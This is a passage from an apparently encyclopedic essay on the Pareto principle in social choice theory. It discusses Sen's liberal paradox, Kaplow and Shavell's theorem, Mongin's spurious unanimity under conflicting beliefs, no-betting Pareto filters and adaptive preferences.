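Sen also doubted that the men would trade. Lewd could hardly make sure that Prude read the book, and one of them might believe in minding his own business. Chang treats the problem of enforcement as practical, since it does not show that the trade would be bad if it happened. Chang says that if one of them refuses on principle, he does not prefer p to l all things considered, so preference-Pareto no longer ranks p higher. Sen could reply that p would still make both men happier. But Chang thinks a Pareto principle based on happiness loses its moral force when one of its supposed beneficiaries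 would rather forgo the benefit. He imagines a society of one woman, who would enjoy a book but does not read it because of a moral commitment. A principle based only on her enjoyment would rank her reading it higher, but respect for her rights suggests the opposite.

The example shows that nobody should make her read the book. Like the authority view of unanimity, it leaves open whether her life would go better if she read it.

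In 1976, Sen made a different proposal, which keeps the rights unchanged but restricts which preferences count when applying the Pareto principle. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book and still believe that the choice is up to Prude. He would then not want his mischievous preference to count in society's ranking of the options. As Chang describes the proposal, rights and the Pareto principle never conflict if at least one person respects other people's rights, always prefers the outcome that respects them, and wants that preference to count. In the example, if Lewd wants only his rights-respecting preference to count, the preferences that count no longer unanimously favor p over l, and the order l, o, p remains.

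This proposal avoids having an outsider decide which of Lewd's preferences are respectable. However, it works only if Prude or Lewd wants some of their own preferences not to count. Otherwise, the cycle remains. The proposal also does not bring preferences into line with wellbeing in general. The two smokers who prefer cheap tobacco presumably want that preference to count, even though cheap tobacco is bad for them.

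Other people may also have preferences about Prude and Lewd's contract. Suppose a neighbour who believes in inalienable rights objects to it. Chang sees no reason to count the two men's preferences about each other but ignore the neighbour's preference about both of them. If all three count, the contract is not a Pareto improvement, though the neighbour's objection gives him no right to stop it. In a large population there will often be someone who objects in this way, and then preference-Pareto won't rank the options.

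### External and antisocial preferences

One could instead exclude meddlesome preferences even if the people who hold them want them counted. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external* preferences, which concern how these go to others. A white applicant to a segregated law school has a personal preference for segregation if he favours it because it improves his chances of a place, and an external one if he favours it because he despises black people. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, because otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much others respected or liked her.

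Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting the people who have them. Chang agrees that the phrase begs the question. He thinks a better argument starts from the content of a preference. Utilitarians add up preferences because they want to give everyone's interests equal weight, and a Nazi who prefers that Jews get less simply because they are Jews is demanding that utilitarians weigh interests unequally.

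The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude a narrower set of preferences, antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarian morality on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi would therefore ignore Lewd's pleasure in Prude's discomfort, while Dworkin would ignore both men's wishes about each other. Either exclusion breaks the unanimity for p.

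These arguments mostly concern utilitarian sums, where a large enough majority of bigots can outweigh a small minority. The Pareto principle is less vulnerable because it requires unanimity, which a minority prevents by objecting to its own mistreatment. External preferences can decide the principle's verdict only when nobody is opposed, and then it is harder to object that they sacrifice one person to another's prejudice.

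Altruism is harder to deal with. Dworkin's definition covers kindness as well as malice, so he would exclude a wish that someone else do well. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences, including the extra concern people have for family and friends, but later adopted Dworkin's view. That view has some merit. If Ben wants a holiday and his sister Ann wants him to have one, counting both preferences gives Ben's holiday more weight than a holiday for someone with no sister. Chang adds that people tend to sympathise most with those who resemble them, so altruism can bring nepotism and tribalism into public policy.

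But Dworkin went further and excluded even preferences about one's own conduct if they depend on external ones, such as wanting less of a good provided that others get more. Chang points out that a planner following this rule would have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, count their time and effort as a loss, and look for policies that made them recycle less. Chang therefore counts preferences about one's own life even if they come from moral or altruistic beliefs, and excludes only those about how others should live.

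This solves the problem with the recyclers, but a difficulty remains. Suppose everyone in a town would gladly pay a small tax to relieve a famine abroad. If one excludes their preferences about the famine, only each resident's preference for keeping her money remains, so the preferences that count are unanimously against the tax. This result may be right about the residents' own wellbeing, but it is a terrible conclusion about what the town should do. Anyone who excludes altruism has to treat the result as a claim about who benefits, and consider the famine's victims before deciding anything. Chang avoids the problem by excluding external preferences only when people's preferences conflict, and counting all preferences when everyone agrees.

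### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in the opposite direction, using the Pareto principle against principles of fairness. The abstract of *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) defines a non-welfarist view as one that attaches some importance to things other than the effects of policies on individuals' utilities. An example is the view that the punishment should fit the crime.

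The theorem is about a social welfare function W, which gives every possible state of the world a score. Its proof is short:

1. Suppose W does not depend only on utilities. Then there are two states, y and z, in which everyone has the same utility but which get different scores. Say punishments fit the crimes in y and not in z, and W(y) = 10 while W(z) = 9.
2. Give everyone in z a little more of some good that they all want, and call the result x. Everyone has more utility in x than in z, and therefore more than in y.
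3. Suppose W is continuous in that good, so that a small enough addition changes the score by as little as one likes. Choose an amount that raises it from 9 to, say, 9.1.
4. Then W(y) is greater than W(x), and the function ranks y above x although everyone has more utility in x. This violates the weak form of the Pareto principle.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who gives independent weight to fairness must sometimes favour a legal rule that makes every person worse off.

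The proof works whatever the utilities measure, but the accusation that fairness sometimes makes everyone worse off requires them to measure wellbeing. If they represent preferences, the believer in fairness must sometimes favour a rule that everyone disprefers, but that rule need not be worse for anyone. Chang says that Kaplow and Shavell assume people fully understand how different situations affect their wellbeing. This assumption excludes the case of the villagers who did not know about the arsenic in their well, but not that of Prude and Lewd, who understand everything and prefer p for reasons that may have nothing to do with their own good. A liberal who ranks l above p goes against both men's preferences, but if their wellbeing depends only on what they themselves read, she has chosen what is better for both.

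The theorem therefore has the moral force Kaplow and Shavell want only if its input is wellbeing. It is then a serious problem for a retributivist, who ranks y above x even though everyone's life goes better in x. But it is no longer an objection to a liberal who ignores malicious wishes because she thinks satisfying them does people no good, since her ranking depends only on wellbeing. Kaplow and Shavell would resist this, because they count the satisfaction of every preference as part of welfare, including external preferences and "tastes for fairness".

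### Replies to the theorem

In his reply, Chang accepts preference-Pareto for the sake of argument and makes fairness subordinate to it. On his view, everyone has a right to the fairest feasible outcome, and people give up this right only when all of them prefer another outcome. His reply does not depend on the difference between preference and wellbeing.

He illustrates this with Prude and Lewd, who now also have a fixed amount of wealth to divide. Any given amount would benefit them equally, and each further unit benefits them less, so an equal division satisfies their personal preferences best. Lewd has a grudge against Prude and would like him to be poor. The fairest outcome is that Lewd reads the book and they share the wealth equally. Since both would rather Prude read it, Chang's procedure switches to that option and keeps the equal shares. A utilitarian who counted Lewd's malice would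 also have Prude read the book, but would give him less than half the wealth. Fairness thus affects the outcome, and the result never goes against a unanimous preference.

This is possible because Chang gives up continuity. In the proof, x is z plus a small benefit for everyone. Chang's ranking moves x above y as soon as everyone prefers x to y, however small the benefit. He regards such jumps as normal when one principle has absolute priority over another, and says social choice theorists seldom require continuity. So the theorem shows only that one cannot combine the Pareto principle, independent weight for fairness and this kind of continuity, and Chang thinks continuity matters least of the three.

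Kaplow and Shavell find the jumps odd. Suppose everyone is better off under one legal regime than under another, but one man is better off by only a penny. On Chang's view, fairness is irrelevant to comparing the two regimes, but it becomes relevant if the first regime is changed so that the man is a penny worse off than under the second. Chang answers that this two-penny change makes a difference in kind, because the man now has to bear a loss so that others can have what they want.

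That is a good answer if fairness is a protection that people can waive. It helps less if, as many retributivists believe, criminals deserve punishment whether or not anybody wants them punished, because nobody then has a right that they could waive. Chang's procedure can also rank two options differently depending on which other options are feasible, which many theorists would count against it.

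Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang published a comment on the theorem in 2003. They accepted that the theorem holds for a society whose members have one given set of utility functions, but argued that welfarism, as social choice theorists understand it, also requires the same ranking of utility levels to apply whatever utility functions people have. For example, two countries might each compare policies only by their citizens' utilities, but one might give extra weight to its worst-off citizens because of an old injustice. Its choice of weights would then depend on something other than utilities. They argued that ruling this out requires further assumptions, such as that the ranking of two options does not depend on irrelevant information.

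Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, a reply with the same title as their original paper, agree with this but call it irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they wanted to criticise affect decisions inside a single society. For example, someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime prefers a regime where punishments fit to one where they never do, even if each person's utility is the same in both. They are right about that example, but their answer leaves room for the view that fairness determines only how much weight each person's utility gets.

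In *Pareto versus Welfare*, the legal scholar Robert Hockett (2008) argues that choosing such weights is unavoidable, because even an economist who counts only preferences has to decide whose preferences to count and how to combine them. Most economists leave out animals' preferences, for example. These decisions express a standard, and a standard applies to people whatever they prefer, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who would prefer to go faster. Hockett would write the standard into the social welfare function, so that a state of the world is better, other things equal, if people have found the right standard and use it. The function then depends on more than preferences and can conflict with preference-Pareto.

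A preferencist can accept the first half of this argument. Adding up everyone's utilities with equal weight involves a value judgement, but the sum still rises whenever everyone gets more of what they prefer. The conflict arises only if using the right standard makes the world better in itself, and she can deny that it does. She will find it harder to avoid Hockett's demand that "better off" and "worse off" be judged by the same standard. If "worse off" means only that people have less of what they prefer, the liberal who gives Lewd the book makes both men worse off without necessarily harming either.

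## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Prude and Lewd know exactly what each option would bring. People asked about a new motorway or trade treaty usually don't, and they may all favour it because they expect different things from it. An observer can apply the Pareto principle *ex ante*, to people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, or *ex post*, to their rankings of the final outcomes. Some economists accept preference-Pareto ex post but reject it ex ante, because people can agree on a risky option while disagreeing about both what is likely and what is desirable.

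### Mongin's bridge

Mongin imagines a poor country, L, with old crafts and traditional farming. Its neighbour across the river, T, has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of L agree. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in many goods, people and techniques from T, and hopes they will end a way of life it considers backward. Everyone else wants to keep that way of life, and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it, because they think T's businessmen will ignore such a small country. So everyone in L wants the bridge. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* because people agree on a ranking but have conflicting reasons for it. He thinks the organisation should not base its case for the bridge on this agreement.

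Let E be the event that T's businesses move in. Let c be the outcome in which L modernises and c′ the outcome in which its old way of life survives. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.8 and wants c, while person 2 gives it 0.2 and wants c′. For each of them, the outcome they want has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. Now take an act a that leads to c if E happens and to c′ otherwise. Its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, is:

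- for person 1, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- for person 2, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Mongin compares a with its mirror image b, which leads to c′ if E happens and to c otherwise. Both people expect only 0.2 from b, so both prefer a. But if they shared a single probability p for E, person 1 would expect p from a and 1 − p from b, and person 2 would expect the reverse. Person 1 would then prefer a only if p were above 0.5, and person 2 only if p were below 0.5, so no single probability makes a the better option for both.

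More generally, a person prefers a to b if and only if [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)] is positive. Both brackets are positive for person 1 and negative for person 2, so both people prefer a to b even though they disagree about the probabilities and the utilities.

Neither person has to be irrational, and unlike the two smokers, who want something that is bad for them, each may be right about which outcome would be better for them. The problem lies in their conflicting beliefs. Whatever happens, act a will give one of them the outcome they didn't want.

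Such cases are common, at least in theory. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the standard basis for expected utility with personal probabilities, let one divide an event into parts of any probability. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy these axioms, their probabilities differ even slightly, and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, then they will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many pairs of acts.

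### The argument from reasons

Mongin's objection follows from his requirement that the observer's reasons for a ranking come from the members' own reasons. In L, the members' reasons conflict, and the observer would need a further principle, which the members did not supply, to decide between them. So their agreement does not compel the observer either to favour the bridge or to oppose it. An observer who favours it must have sided with one of the two groups, and then the unanimity has played no part in the decision.

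A critic could say the two groups do share a reason, since both think the bridge will probably bring about what they want. Mongin grants that people might agree if their reasons were described in other ways. But he answers that in expected utility theory, only the probabilities of events and the utilities of outcomes can justify ranking one act above another, and the groups disagree about both.

Mongin also thinks the argument works without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make its poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the old way of life to go but regret the comfort, because the poor will then demand more say in politics. "Sentimentalists" want the comfort but regret losing the old way of life. If each group cares more about the effect it wants than about the one it regrets, both support the bridge. He says the observer again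 has no reason to follow them.

This version is less persuasive, because nobody is mistaken and both groups will get what they expect. The economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. They compare two trades:

- Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana. They swap, so that she has both apples and he has both bananas.
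- Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33 on average.

The same equations describe both trades, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas an onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of preferring apples.

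This contrast depends on what probabilities are. Gilboa and colleagues think there is no agreed way to calculate the chance of a war in the Middle East next year, but that people can still give each other evidence about it, ask experts and change their minds. They reject two other views. One is that scientists can measure probabilities such as the chance of expensive oil, in which case Ann and Bill could look it up and would have nothing left to bet on. The other is that probabilities are only a mathematical device for describing choices, in which case Ann's 2/3 could no more be mistaken, or be a matter for experts, than Alice's taste for apples.

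On this view the cynics and sentimentalists look more like Alice and Bob. The comparison is imperfect because Alice can have her apples whatever Bob eats, while the two groups must live in the same country. The cynics' wish to keep the poor out of politics is also an unattractive other-regarding preference. These may be good grounds for distrusting the agreement, but the only ground Mongin gives is that the groups' reasons conflict.

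### The urn

Mongin rejects a narrower principle because of an example about an urn. Under this principle, an observer must follow unanimous preferences if and only if people also rank both the probabilities and the utilities in the same way. If conflicting reasons were the only problem, the observer could follow unanimous preferences in such cases.

The urn holds many black balls and very few white ones, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The observer sees neither ball. Everyone knows how the experiment works. The observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (0 or 2) or odd (1).

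Suppose both say that an even total is less likely. Someone who drew a black ball would not say this, because the other person probably drew black too, which would make the total 0. Someone who drew a white ball would say it, because the total is then probably 1. So the observer can work out that both drew white balls and that the total is 2. The observer should therefore be certain that the total is even, although each of the two people gives this a probability of 1 per cent.

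The same thing happens with preferences. If the two people can win the same prize by betting on either an odd or an even total, both prefer to bet on odd. They want the same prize and agree on how likely an odd total is. An observer who followed their shared preference would choose the losing bet. Mongin shows more generally that an observer who obeys expected utility theory and accepts the narrower principle must also endorse every unanimous judgement that one event is more likely than another.

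The agreement would disappear if the two told each other their answers, since each could then infer that the other had drawn a white ball. Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases one exchange would not be enough, and that people might have to keep exchanging revised opinions indefinitely before the observer could safely rely on them.

### The impossibility of Bayesian aggregation

There is also a mathematical argument against ex ante preference-Pareto. Suppose that the observer and everyone in the group obey Savage's axioms, and that the observer respects the group's unanimous preferences. If people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, the weak form of the Pareto principle forces the observer to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. The strong form leads to a contradiction.

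Suppose the observer gives E probability q and values each outcome by the weighted sum of the utilities of persons 1 and 2, with weights w₁ and w₂. Then c is worth w₁ to the observer, c′ is worth w₂, and the expected value of a minus that of b is (2q − 1)(w₁ − w₂). Both people prefer a, so the principle requires this difference to be positive. The observer must therefore either think E more likely than not and give person 1 more weight, or think E less likely than not and give person 2 more weight. Either way, the observer sides with the same person about both the facts and the values. An observer who weights the two people equally values a and b equally, which violates the principle.

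Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2016) describes the general problem as a trilemma in which one has to give up expected utility theory, the ex ante criterion of social welfare, or the ex post criterion.

Peter Hammond and other members of the ex post school give up ex ante preference-Pareto. Their observer uses people's rankings of final outcomes to work out how good each outcome is for society, and then applies his own probabilities. In the bridge example, he would form a view about whether T's businesses will move in and then weigh the two groups' interests, without treating unanimity as decisive. Mongin finds this safe but not very informative, because the school doesn't say how the observer should arrive at those probabilities. He also points out that people's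 ex ante preferences are still useful as evidence, since in the urn example the observer can infer from them what each person drew.

Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse defend the ex ante principle by arguing that no outcome is really final. "L modernises" is itself a gamble on further events, so an economist who refuses to follow unanimous preferences over gambles should not follow them over so-called outcomes either. Mongin thinks this is a powerful criticism of the ex post school. But as Mongin and Pivato note, even Hild, Jeffrey and Risse concede that spurious unanimity is a problem for the ex ante principle.

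One can also relax what rationality requires of the observer. Suppose the observer adds up everyone's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Act a then scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and act b scores 0.4, so the observer prefers a, as both people do. But the observer in effect gives person 1's utility a weight of 0.8 if E happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and does the reverse for person 2. Some critics object that how good an outcome is for society then depends on which event produced it, and that the observer has no beliefs of his own.

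In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the ex ante principle only to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. This excludes the bridge. The restricted principle leads to an observer whose utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and whose probabilities are an average of theirs. Mongin and Pivato object that averaged probabilities can be badly wrong when people have private information, as in the urn example. They prefer to distinguish an objective source of uncertainty, about which everyone has the same probabilities, from a subjective one. Their observer follows unanimous preferences only when no subjective uncertainty remains, and the observer's beliefs about the subjective source need not depend on the group's beliefs.

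### Four filters

A regulator deciding whether to allow a deal between two banks may only need to know whether their agreement deserves respect. The regulator doesn't need a complete ranking of everything society could do. Several economists have proposed tests for whether an agreement deserves respect, which can be seen as filters on unanimous preferences.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in slides for *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a simple bet that can be used to test the Pareto principles. Joe is 90 per cent sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100. They must cut the pillow open to find out who is right, and they will split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55 on average, although together they are certain to lose $50.

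Under Gilboa and colleagues' **No-betting Pareto**, a trade is acceptable if everyone it affects prefers it and they would all still gain under at least one shared probability assignment. Nobody has to actually hold that assignment. The pillow bet fails because Joe gains only if the chance of a natural filling is above 62.5 per cent, and Bob only if it is below 37.5 per cent.

The filter does allow people with different beliefs to share risks. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but is afraid to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. He puts up the million in return for half the profit, which is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above about 18 per cent. Agnes risks nothing under the deal, so they would both want it whether they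 both held his belief or both held hers.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief of this kind exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people involved, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one possible state of the world. A regulator can check this condition without knowing what anyone believes. The pillow bet fails it under equal weights, because the sum of utilities falls whatever is in the pillow.

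In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose a stricter condition, **unanimity Pareto**, which requires that everyone gain according to each person's actual beliefs. They explain the difference with two parents. A mother whose children want to trade with each other might ask them for one consistent story in which both gain, which is the no-betting Pareto test. A father whose daughter wants to trade with a stranger might ask whether she honestly thinks the stranger will gain too. If she doesn't, she is exploiting what she takes to be the stranger's mistake.

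Agnes and Barry's deal passes this filter, but a similar one does not. Ada has no money to invest and would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. She is 90 per cent sure of success and thinks the effort is worthwhile. Her investor, Babbage, puts the chance of success at 30 per cent. At those odds he is happy to risk his money, but he would advise his daughter not to take Ada's side of the deal.

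**The belief-neutral criterion.** In the finished paper, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) consider every mixture of people's beliefs, which in the pillow case means every probability of natural filling from 10 to 90 per cent. An arrangement is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone, and the alternative can vary with the belief. If natural filling had a 90 per cent chance, Joe would expect to gain $55 from the bet and Bob to lose $105, so both would do better if they called it off and Bob paid Joe $80. At 10 per cent, both would do better if they called it off and Joe paid Bob $80. At 50 per cent, both would do better if they called it off with no payment. The bet is therefore inefficient whichever of them is right.

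An arrangement is efficient if no such alternative exists under any of the beliefs, and many arrangements are neither efficient nor inefficient. Ann and Bill's bet on oil counts as efficient because it destroys nothing and they don't mind risk, but no-betting Pareto does not count it as an improvement. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies the same problem for a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted, and characterises how such a planner would choose.

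**Belief-consistent Pareto**, from Qu's *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (2017), modifies no-betting Pareto by requiring the shared belief to match people's own probabilities for any event whose probability they all agree on. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob can buy another pillow for $90. Both think it has a 10 per cent chance of containing goose down, in which case they will resell it and make $30 each. Otherwise they bet on whether it contains feather or polyester, and the loser pays the winner $10 and covers the price of the pillow. Alice thinks polyester has an 80 per cent chance and feather 10 per cent, and Bob thinks the reverse, so each expects to gain $1.

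No-betting Pareto accepts this bet, because Alice and Bob would both expect to gain if they both thought goose down had a 70 per cent chance, feather 20 and polyester 10. But they agree that goose down has only a 10 per cent chance. Qu's filter rejects the bet because, with goose down kept at 10 per cent, no division of the remaining 90 per cent between feather and polyester would lead both to expect a gain.

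### The bridge again

None of these filters ranks a above b, since no probability makes a better than b for both people. However, the people of L are choosing between a bridge and no bridge, which is a different comparison from the one in Mongin's algebra.

Without a bridge, L keeps its old way of life but lacks the extra convenience. Say this is worth −0.1 to person 1, slightly less than c′, and 0.7 to person 2. Person 1 then gains from the bridge at any probability of E, because she would like T's businesses to come but loses nothing if they stay away. Person 2 gains as long as the probability is below 0.3. The bridge is therefore better for both at person 2's own belief, 0.2, so the agreement passes no-betting Pareto. But if person 1's belief is correct, person 2 can expect only 0.2 from the bridge, much less than the 0.7 he would get without it.

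In the table, Eₚ[uᵢ(f)] is person i's expected utility from f under the probabilities p. Every filter except the belief-neutral criterion applies only when everyone affected prefers f to g.

| Filter | Condition | Joe and Bob's bet | Bridge over no bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting Pareto | For some p, Eₚ[uᵢ(f)] > Eₚ[uᵢ(g)] for every i | Rejects | Accepts |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | The same, but p must keep the probability of any event on which everyone agrees | Rejects | Accepts |
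| Unanimity Pareto | Eₚ[uᵢ(f)] > Eₚ[uᵢ(g)] for every i, when p is any person's own belief | Rejects | Rejects |
| Belief-neutral criterion | g is inefficient if, for every mixture p of people's beliefs, some alternative is better for everyone | Bet is inefficient | Neither is inefficient |

Mongin's story is therefore a weaker case of betting than his algebra suggests. Mongin and Pivato later gave an example that fits the algebra better. A bridge will connect a rich, unspoilt island with a poor, crowded mainland. The islanders want and expect most of the traffic to go from the island to the mainland, while the mainlanders want and expect the reverse. If each community would lose as much from unwanted traffic as it would gain from the traffic it wants, there is no belief they could share under which both would expect to gain, so the bridge fails no-betting Pareto too.

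Anyone still troubled by the bridge in L has a reason to prefer unanimity Pareto. Person 1 supports the bridge because she expects it to destroy something person 2 cares about, and the weaker filters do not take this into account.

### People without precise probabilities

Many people could not say whether the chance of some event is 0.6 or 0.7. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and often represent it by the set of probabilities a person finds plausible. In one model, maxmin expected utility, a cautious person values an option at its lowest expected utility across the probabilities in her set.

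Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, extend their filter to such people. Suppose one person will receive a dollar if E happens and another will receive a dollar if it doesn't, and they agree to take 50 cents each instead. If neither minds ordinary risk, the trade can't make both strictly better off under any single probability. But if both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, each values the original position at 20 cents and the sure payment at 50. Their shared ambiguity therefore justifies the trade, and it would be odd to dismiss it as a bet.

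Ambiguity also produces a new impossibility result. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, assume that a person judges x at least as good as y only if x is at least as good under every probability she finds plausible. Otherwise she withholds judgement. They think society should respect shared reservations as well as shared preferences, so they propose that if nobody judges x at least as good as y, society should not do so either.

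In their example, the politicians Ann and Bob both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for some event. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. A reform gives Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and gives Bob the reverse. The reform's expected utility is 10 for Ann at a probability of 0.8, and 10 for Bob at 0.2, so neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. The principle therefore forbids society from concluding it. But the reform gives one of them 30 and the other −70 whatever happens, so a society that gives them equal weight will judge the status quo better under every probability.

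Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's tastes are diverse enough, a society that follows this principle can take more than one person's tastes into account only if those people all hold the same single, precise probability. Sharing the same set of plausible probabilities isn't enough. By contrast, Eric Danan and others showed in 2016 that the ordinary Pareto principle allows society to give weight to everyone as long as they all find at least one probability plausible in common.

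Rejecting the new principle avoids the impossibility. Ann hesitates because the probability might be 0.8 and Bob because it might be 0.2, so their shared reservation is itself a kind of spurious unanimity, even though their beliefs are identical. Kurata and Nakamura accept this point and restrict the principle to options on which people's tastes do not conflict. Society can then add up everyone's utilities, but it has to allow for a range of probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob would now both get 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob those from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo, so society must not adopt Ann's most optimistic figure, 0.8, and approve the reform.

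### Wanted trades and shared errors

Under every filter, some people who get what they want don't count as better off. Ada and Babbage both want their deal, but unanimity Pareto doesn't support it because Babbage privately thinks Ada is making a mistake. Many businesses start with founders who are more optimistic than their backers. Qu objects that unanimity Pareto and the belief-neutral criterion would disallow many more trades than his own filter, and that this could reduce economic activity.

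The objection is strongest if a regulator uses a filter to forbid trades. Gilboa and colleagues imagine that firms might have to show a regulator a shared belief under which a large deal benefits all parties. They are cautious about recommending this, and think the case for it is best when institutions such as pension funds bet with other people's money. They don't hold that consumer sovereignty extends to beliefs, but they can imagine someone arguing that adults may knowingly bet with their own money. Nehring defends his two investors on the same liberal grounds, which concern only their right to bet.

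A filter implies less when it is read as a claim about what is better. If a trade fails no-betting Pareto, people's agreement to it doesn't show that they would be better off with it, but it doesn't follow that they would be better off without it. No-betting Pareto also doesn't require people to undo a bet if at least one of them still wants it. Someone who enjoys gambling for its own sake may gain from a bet even at fair odds, as long as her utility includes the fun.

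No-betting Pareto can also allow a bet in stages. Gayer and colleagues construct two successive trades, each of which some shared belief justifies. A belief justifies the first trade only if it gives an event a probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second only if it gives the same event a probability between 3/5 and 2/3. Together the trades amount to a bet that no shared belief justifies. The example depends on an intermediate step that changes the total wealth in each state. Gayer and colleagues prove that if every trade keeps these totals constant, no series of approved trades can add up to a bet that starts from risk-free positions.

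A different problem is that the shared belief can be absurd. Suppose someone adds to the description of a bet a possibility in which it brings everyone eternal bliss, and both gamblers give this possibility no chance. Both would gain under a belief that makes eternal bliss likely enough, so no-betting Pareto accepts the bet. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that one must choose the list of possibilities with care. But they resist requiring the shared belief to respect what people agree on, because if two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and both could then be wrong about other things too.

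Qu's filter excludes the bliss, because everyone agrees that its probability is zero. He thinks that paternalism has little justification where people's beliefs do not conflict. An example from Mongin and Pivato counts against this view. Exactly one of three events has happened, and Alice and Bob both initially assign them probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Option f gives both of them 1 if the first or third event has happened and 0 if the second has. Option g does the reverse. Alice then learns privately that the third event has not happened, and Bob learns privately that the first has not.

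| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first event | 0.96 | 0 |
| Probability of the second event | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the third event | 0 | 0.96 |
| Expected utility of f | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Expected utility of g | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both strongly prefer f. But together they have ruled out the first and third events, so the second must have happened, and f will give them nothing. Mongin and Pivato call this "complementary ignorance" and use it against the 2004 proposal to average beliefs. It is also a counterexample to the later filters, because Alice and Bob agree that the second event has a 4 per cent chance, so f is better for both by her belief, by his and by any mixture of the two. Qu's filter even requires the shared belief to give the second event the same mistaken 4 per cent chance.

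An observer who knows what each of them has learned should choose g, against their unanimous preference. An observer who knows only their current probabilities could reach the same conclusion if he also knew the probabilities they started with. But this requires reasoning about where their beliefs came from, which none of the filters involves. The filters also take people's tastes as given. The two smokers agree about what tobacco does, and their preference for cheap tobacco passes no-betting, unanimity and belief-consistent Pareto.

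## Preferences adapted to limited options

People's options often shape their preferences. Suppose a town cannot send its children to university, and after a generation nobody there wants to go. Preference-Pareto then implies that the town is no worse off without university places, even though people lost interest only because they could not go.

The social theorist Jon Elster called this process *adaptive preference formation* in his essay "Sour Grapes" (1982), named after the fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. If social choice should satisfy people's wants, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss, since the fox does not want them. Elster objected that the fox's lack of interest cannot justify keeping it from the grapes, because it lost interest as a result of being kept from them.

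The fable conflates a change in belief with a change in desire. One taste would correct a fox that falsely believes the grapes are sour, but better information would not bring back the desire of a fox that has stopped wanting grapes, because that fox isn't mistaken about them.

Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city, and prefers the city because she knows what each is like, has learned her preference. She will probably still prefer the city if she has to go back to the village, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change.

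He also distinguished it from deliberate character planning. A Stoic who trains herself to want only what she can have is changing her desires on purpose. Adaptation happens without the person intending it, because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what one cannot get. Elster thought the results often differ too, since a person who plans her character comes to value what she has more highly, whereas the fox runs down what it cannot have. (Preferences that another party shapes on purpose raise further questions about that party's interests.)

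The Stoic, the fox and the person who has tried both lives may all rank the options the same way, so an observer who knows only their rankings cannot tell them apart.

### The settled and the restless islanders

A state-dependent preference varies with the arrangement the person lives under. Let x Pᵢˣ y mean that person i, while living under x, strictly prefers x to y, and let x Pᵢʸ y mean that she has this preference while living under y. Suppose the people of an island can live by fishing (x) or by tourism (y).

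| | Everyone's preference while fishing | Everyone's preference while in tourism |
|---|---|---|
| Settled islanders | x Pᵢˣ y | y Pᵢʸ x |
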